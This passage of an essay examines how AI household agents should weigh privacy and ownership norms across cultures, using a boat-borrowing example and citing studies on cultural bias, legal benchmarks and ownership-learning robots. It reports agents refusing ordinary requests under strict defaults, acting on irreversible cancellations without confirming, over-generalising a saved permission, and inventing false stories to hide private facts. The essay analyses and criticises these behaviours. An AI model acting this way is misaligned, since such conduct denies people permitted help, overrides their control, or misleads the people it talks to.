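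Researchers disagree about the cause. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports the same lean in models from the United States, the EU and China, and in one built by a Saudi-Chinese partnership. If training data were the cause, models trained heavily on Chinese or Arabic text should lean less, but they didn't clearly do so. The paper attributes the result largely to the test, a ten-question survey in English. The size of the lean is therefore less certain than its appearance across these models suggests.

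No default is neutral, as the reply says, but that doesn't make them all equally bad. A model that leans towards American answers at least resembles one society's customs, and its answers shift when someone names another country. The strictest-rule default combines the most restrictive answers from many societies, and it stays the same even when someone says the cousin lives in Turkey.

The default might not offset the agent's lean toward Western norms either. Where Western owners expect relatives to ask before borrowing, following the strictest ownership norm would push the agent further in that direction. None of these studies covered borrowing a relative's boat, so the agent's lean on that question is a guess.

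### When the export is deliberate

EU leaders have openly said they want their rules to spread. When the GDPR took effect, Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, said of privacy, "We want to set the global standard" (quoted by ITIF). A company that adopts the strictest-rule default also chooses to apply some people's norms to others, whereas a model's Western lean may be unintended.

The cousin misses his Saturday on the water whether a designer chose the rule or the model picked it up from English-language websites. But a deliberate rule is better for him in one respect, because the company can publish it, critics can object to it, and the company can withdraw it. A bias learned in training is harder to notice, and people may mistake the model's answers for common sense.

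A deliberate choice does change what the company has to justify. If it favored one region's norms by accident, it can say that it didn't know, but if it chose the rule, it must have had a reason, and the people the rule burdens can fairly ask what it was. The cousin might accept "We want to protect people in danger," at least for questions about where someone is. If the reason is "It was cheaper to build one version," then he, like the customers in Columbiana, is worse off so that the company can save money.

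Developers also can't claim indefinitely that they didn't know about the Western lean. Researchers have now reported it many times, so a developer that leaves it in place is close to choosing it. The developer could reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to remove the lean completely, but that wouldn't excuse the strictest-rule default, which it can decline to adopt.

If a company adopts a worldwide rule, its agent should explain refusals honestly. It could tell the cousin that its maker doesn't let it lend things without the owner's permission. He may still be annoyed, but he won't think that the woman turned him down or that his village's customs about boats have changed.

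## Narrower ways to use strict rules

A company can reject the strictest-rule default and still use strict rules for some acts or some people. Designers liked the full default largely because they could apply it without knowing anything about the people involved. There are at least five ways to modify it, and each gives up some of that convenience.

### Strict rules for grave or permanent harm

Under the first modification, the agent follows the strictest norm when it estimates that an act could do grave or permanent harm. Otherwise it does whatever is most likely to be right. The error-cost threshold supports this, since caution makes the most sense when a wrongful disclosure would do far more harm than a wrongful refusal.

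The company could prepare much of the information in advance by listing acts such as giving out a home address, revealing a diagnosis or selling someone's property. The agent can apply that list without knowing a family's customs, but it still needs to know them for acts that aren't on the list.

Lending the boat for a day wouldn't be on the list, so the agent could send the code if the woman has lent her cousin the boat before. The question about Lisbon is harder because the cousin can't be made to forget the answer. On a literal reading, every disclosure is therefore permanent, and the agent would apply the world's strictest privacy norm even to "she's out". So the company should also require a permanent harm to be fairly serious before the strictest rule applies. The agent would then tell him about Lisbon unless it had some reason to think she was in danger.

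The agent may not know about the danger. A woman hiding from a violent brother might never have mentioned him to her agent, so his question would look just like the cousin's. Refusing can also do serious, permanent harm, as in the sinking boat case. If a company considered only the harm from sharing, its agent would be strictest in some of the cases where it most needs to act.

The agent also has to notice that an act is permanent before doing it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes tests in which a request to cancel something matched more than one record. In one version, the model Qwen3.5-27B often cancelled a record without asking which one the user meant. In 63% of those runs, its final message mentioned the other match, after the cancellation had gone through. A home agent that behaved this way might send the key code to one cousin and then mention that the woman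 has two cousins with the same name.

### Norms with a connection to the act

The agent could instead look up only the norms of the thing's owner, the person the information describes, and the place, then follow the strictest of those.

In the boat case, the woman is both the owner and the person described. If she still lives by her village's customs, the cousin gets both the boat and an answer. If she moved to the city and now expects people to ask, her norm is stricter than the village's, and the agent waits for her. Customs from other continents don't affect either outcome.

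This greatly reduces vetoes. At a 2% chance of a ban per norm set, three sets produce a veto about 6% of the time, compared with 98% for 190 sets. The gain is smaller for controversial acts, because at a 20% chance per set, three sets still produce a veto about 49% of the time. The woman and her village probably agree more often than these calculations imply, because she grew up there.

There may still be no action that satisfies every rule, for instance when the village requires sharing with kin and the woman, who can't be reached, requires people to ask first. The place may also have more than one set of norms, as in the Congolese villages that BaYaka and Bandongo families share. The designer must also decide whether the cousin's norms count. Leaving them out makes conflicts rarer, but then the person who is refused has no say in the rule.

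A rule can have a real connection to the case and still be unfair. If the village forbids a wife to lend property without her husband's consent, that rule has a real connection to the boat, so the agent would follow it.

### A common minimum, with local norms above it

The third modification can exclude such rules. The agent applies a short list of protections, like Donaldson's minimum, regardless of local custom. Beyond those protections, it follows the local norm, whether strict or relaxed.

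Unless the cousin is a danger to her, both of his requests meet the minimum. The agent would then follow the village's norms, send him the code and tell him about Lisbon.

The law could supply part of the minimum. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" that can work alongside other ways of guiding AI systems. But laws differ from country to country, so they can't serve as a common minimum on their own. A company would need one set of protections for everyone and a separate check against local law, and neither is likely to settle everyday questions such as whether a cousin may borrow a boat.

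The agent also needs to know the local norm, and the woman may not share it. If she left the village partly to get away from relatives who took her things without asking, following its customs would override her wishes. Applying the strictest of the norms connected to the case would have protected her.

### How well models know local norms

An agent that compares connected norms or follows local ones has to know what people in a particular place accept. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested how well language models can estimate this. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They then asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

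| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average rating, compared with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.32 lower |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.64 lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.19 lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.44 lower |

All four models underestimated the measured differences between societies by more than half. The low correlations show that, for many scenarios, the models also poorly predicted which societies were more accepting. They were more accurate about kissing and flirting than about ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar conduct.

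The last column, which matters most for a cautious agent, shows that on average every model rated people as less accepting than they said they were. Suppose the average society would rate lending a cousin the boat without asking at −0.4, and the woman's village would rate it at +0.6, which means acceptable. A model that halves the gap between the two puts the village at +0.1. If it also rates everything 0.4 too low, about the average for these four models, it puts the village at −0.3, and the agent refuses the cousin based on a wrong estimate of his own village's norm.

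When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was second closest. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th nearest among the 90 surveyed societies, depending on the model. An agent that doesn't know which society it is in may therefore follow a mistaken idea of American norms.

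In a test with 16 societies, asking in the local language raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic.

The survey's participants were mostly students and weren't representative of their countries, but the averages for students and for the full sample were almost identical. A bigger limitation is that the examples concern public conduct, so the results are only indirect evidence about boats and whereabouts. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. A company could give its agent survey results instead of relying on what a model learned in training, but someone would first have to survey people about lending and family news.

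Models do better on law when they consider one place at a time. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 385 sets of facts that don't reveal a country and gives the legal result of each in China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent or later approval.

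The benchmark has three kinds of task. A model answers for one named jurisdiction, picks the option with all three correct results, or matches each jurisdiction to a result from a pool. The table shows the share each model got right.

| Model | One jurisdiction | All three in one option | Matching each to its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
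| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

The near-perfect scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models had agreed. The drop in the matching task is still large. GPT-5.6 evidently had the legal knowledge but often assigned a conclusion to the wrong country when it had to match several at once.

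A company could work around this by having its agent ask about each jurisdiction separately and letting ordinary software compare the answers. An auditor would still have trouble checking those answers, because the models often cited the wrong authorities even when their conclusions were right. The benchmark covers contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law but has no section on property or privacy.

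### Asking, and deciding what silence means

The agent can ask the owner or the person described instead of guessing at norms. It sends a short question that names the act, the person and the deadline, then follows the answer or uses a fallback if none comes. The agent needs a way to reach the right person. For news of the sister's illness, that is the sister, not the woman.

Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on what a wrong guess would cost. With p, L and B as before, the agent's best guess has an expected loss of pL or (1 − p)B, whichever is smaller. If the person answers in time with probability r, and an interruption costs her c, asking is worthwhile when

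c < r × min(pL, (1 − p)B).

If the stakes are equal (L = B = 1), lending has a 30% chance of being wrong, and she has a 50% chance of replying, the agent should ask when c, the burden of interrupting her, is below 0.15. The formula assumes that she answers correctly and that waiting does no harm. Under this formula, constant questions are a mistake because c rises as she tires of them.

The best evidence for asking is that general norms poorly predict what individuals accept. *It's My Agent, Not Me* reports a study of 169 people in the United States who judged messages in 60 scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios in which sharing would break a general privacy norm and wrote nine versions of each message, ranging from "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine" to one that named the friend and the support group she attended.

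The participants produced 1,650 sets of judgments. They rejected all nine versions in 13% of the sets, accepted all nine in 15%, and accepted some but not others in 72%. In 87% of cases, therefore, an agent that followed the norm would have withheld something the person was willing to share, though often this was only a vague version.

Participants also disagreed with one another. Two people given the same scenario and role agreed on only 59% of the messages on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same person's judgments in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. Age, attitudes to AI and a general need for privacy were weak predictors of how much someone would accept overall. The situations were imagined and the messages were written in advance, so people may behave differently when the news is about them.

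Participants were also less willing to accept messages that identified someone if an AI agent sent them. Among people receiving news about somebody else, acceptance of messages that named the person was 13 to 15 percentage points lower. So even if the woman usually tells her cousin where she is, she may not want her agent to do it. The researchers warn against inferring a boundary only from a profile or past behaviour. They don't settle whose boundary should prevail when people disagree, but they don't think the agent's user should have sole authority over other people's information.

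An agent that saves a single answer may also apply it too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which a user told an agent to delete a file without checking first. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The woman might tell her agent to "just send him the code" one Saturday and find in August that it has lent the boat for a month. A saved permission should record who asked, for what and for how long.

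None of this helps while the owner isn't answering her phone, as in the original case. Treating silence as a no returns the agent to the owner's-consent norm, while treating it as a yes lets her cousin get almost anything by asking when she is on a plane. A better fallback would vary with the request. When she sets up the agent, she could name a person to ask in her place, allow relatives who have borrowed the boat before to take it for a day, and keep her whereabouts private unless there is an emergency.

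### Learning from correction

An agent can also learn from being corrected. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early example. A Baxter robot clearing a table started to throw away a red object, and a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot recorded that the object was his and that it must not throw away that object or his other belongings. It then left his other red objects alone, and later refused when a second person told it to throw one of his things away.

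In simulations with 20 blocks and three people, the system had to collect or throw away every block that a set of hidden rules allowed. Someone corrected each mistake. The system averaged about 6.3 mistakes per task, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away.

Correction works when an owner can stop a robot's arm in time, but the woman in Lisbon would learn about a wrongful loan only after the boat had gone. The robot was also easy to fool. When the second person said the object was exclusively his, the robot accepted his claim and threw the object away. The cousin could make the same claim about the boat. Tan and colleagues limited the robot's rules to prohibitions and treated everything else as allowed. They left borrowing, rights and duties to later work, so the robot could not have learned that a relative has some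 right to an object.

Later systems ask before they act. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that combines family members' roles with a record of who has used each object to work out a set of plausible owners. When it is too uncertain, it asks a question. In a simulated home with three people and 34 objects, it identified the owners of 98.8% of the objects, compared with 57.4% when it couldn't ask. But it asked about 28 questions, nearly one per object, and most homes contain far more than 34 things. An earlier system, ActOwL, which chooses the questions it expects to be most informative, asked about 20 but got only 67.4% of the owners right.

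An agent can also learn who owns what by watching instead of asking. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) had a robot infer from long observation whether an object belonged to one person, was shared or had no clear owner. It answered every ownership question correctly in a test built on an invented day at an office. The researchers obtained consent from everyone they recorded, because the stored data could identify people. A home agent that watched everybody this way could easily break the privacy norms it was supposed to follow.

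These newer systems find out whose boat it is. They don't find out whether the owner may refuse her cousin.

### An answer between sharing and refusing

In the fifth modification, the agent looks for an act that meets the other person's need without giving everything away. It lists the alternatives, drops any that break a norm it has to respect, and picks the most useful one left. To do this, it has to know what the cousin needs and what he could infer from a partial answer.

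If the person asking only wants to know whether to worry, "She's away until Sunday" may be enough. But a less exact answer isn't always safer. Leaving out the city can make it harder for someone to find her, but a burglar only needs to know that she is away.

A compromise over the boat is harder to find, because lending it for even an hour still requires permission. If the custom only requires that the cousin gets the use of some boat, the agent could satisfy both norms by asking a neighbour to take him out. That wouldn't work if the custom entitles him to this particular boat.

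Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, tested partial answers to questions about private matters. They gave seven models 792 scenarios in which someone such as an employer, acquaintance or partner writes to the user. Each model, acting as the user's agent, replied under one of four instructions. Another model, playing the sender, asked two natural follow-up questions, and then a further model tried to guess the secret. A correct guess scored 1, and a guess in the right general category scored 0.5.

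The replies in the table show each instruction applied to the cousin's question. The leak scores are averages over the seven models. The overall score multiplies one minus the leak score by a rating of how well the reply served both people.

| Instruction | Possible reply | Leak after follow-up | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | "She's in Lisbon with her sister, who's in hospital" | 0.29 | 6.2 points | 0.694 |
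| Leave the secret out | "I'll tell her you asked" | 0.16 | 8.3 points | 0.730 |
| Give a vaguer fact | "She's away for family reasons" | 0.24 | 11.8 points | 0.664 |
| Substitute a false fact | "She's in Ankara for work" | 0.22 | 3.9 points | 0.764 |

Giving a vaguer fact did worst overall, worse even than no protection. It sounded evasive, which prompted more questions, and the agents' answers tended to move back towards the truth. With intimate recipients and secrets about health or similarly sensitive matters, it scored about the same as no protection. A partner who knows about someone's regular appointments can guess what "a health matter" means, and a cousin may know nearly as much.

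The result is less damning than it looks. A vaguer reply often reveals the general category on purpose, which the scoring counts as half a leak even if the user wouldn't mind. The false story won because the judging model rated it almost as useful as the truth, but leaving the secret out leaked less. Differences between scenarios explained 98% of the variation in scores and the choice of instruction explained 1%, so what the agent is asked matters far more than which of these strategies it uses.

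Xiao and colleagues argue that replacing a private fact with a false one isn't deception in the objectionable sense, because users are controlling information about themselves and the recipient still learns what they need. They would exclude medical, legal and safety-critical cases. One of their comparisons is telling a manager "I have a personal appointment" instead of mentioning therapy. But that statement is true, so the example only supports using vaguer facts.

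Their own example also goes beyond the limits they set. In it, a user's partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case, and the agent tells her she has mixed up the names, then invents a different employee and incident. This misleads her about somebody else and about her own memory.

In the boat case, the cousin might repeat the Ankara story to the woman's mother, who would look for her there in an emergency. The study didn't measure consequences like this, and its recipients weren't trying to catch the agent lying. It also drew its scenarios from American privacy norms. Some communities accept a made-up excuse more readily than a blunt refusal, but a company that sells one agent everywhere can't assume that they all do. The agent would do better to say that it can't discuss her plans but will pass on his message, and to repeat that when he asks again.

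### The modifications and the objections

The table compares the five modifications with the three objections to the strictest-rule default.

| Modification | It refuses too often | It imposes strangers' customs | "Strictest" may have no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be strict only about grave or permanent harm | Helps with everyday requests, but can still block emergency help | Remains for acts on the strict list | Remains when sharing and refusing could both do grave harm |
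| Compare only connected norms | Helps a great deal, less so for controversial acts | Mostly answers it, if the agent knows the norms | Remains when the owner and the place disagree |
| Keep a common minimum and follow local norms above it | Helps where local norms are relaxed and the agent knows them | Limits it to the minimum | Mostly answers it, unless one place has several norm sets |
| Ask, with a fallback | Answers it when the right person replies | Answers it for the person asked, though others must live with the reply | Her reply can settle it, but silence needs a separate rule |
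| Find an act between sharing and refusing | Helps when a partial answer meets the need | Does little, since someone still chooses which norms the act must satisfy | Helps only when some act satisfies every norm |
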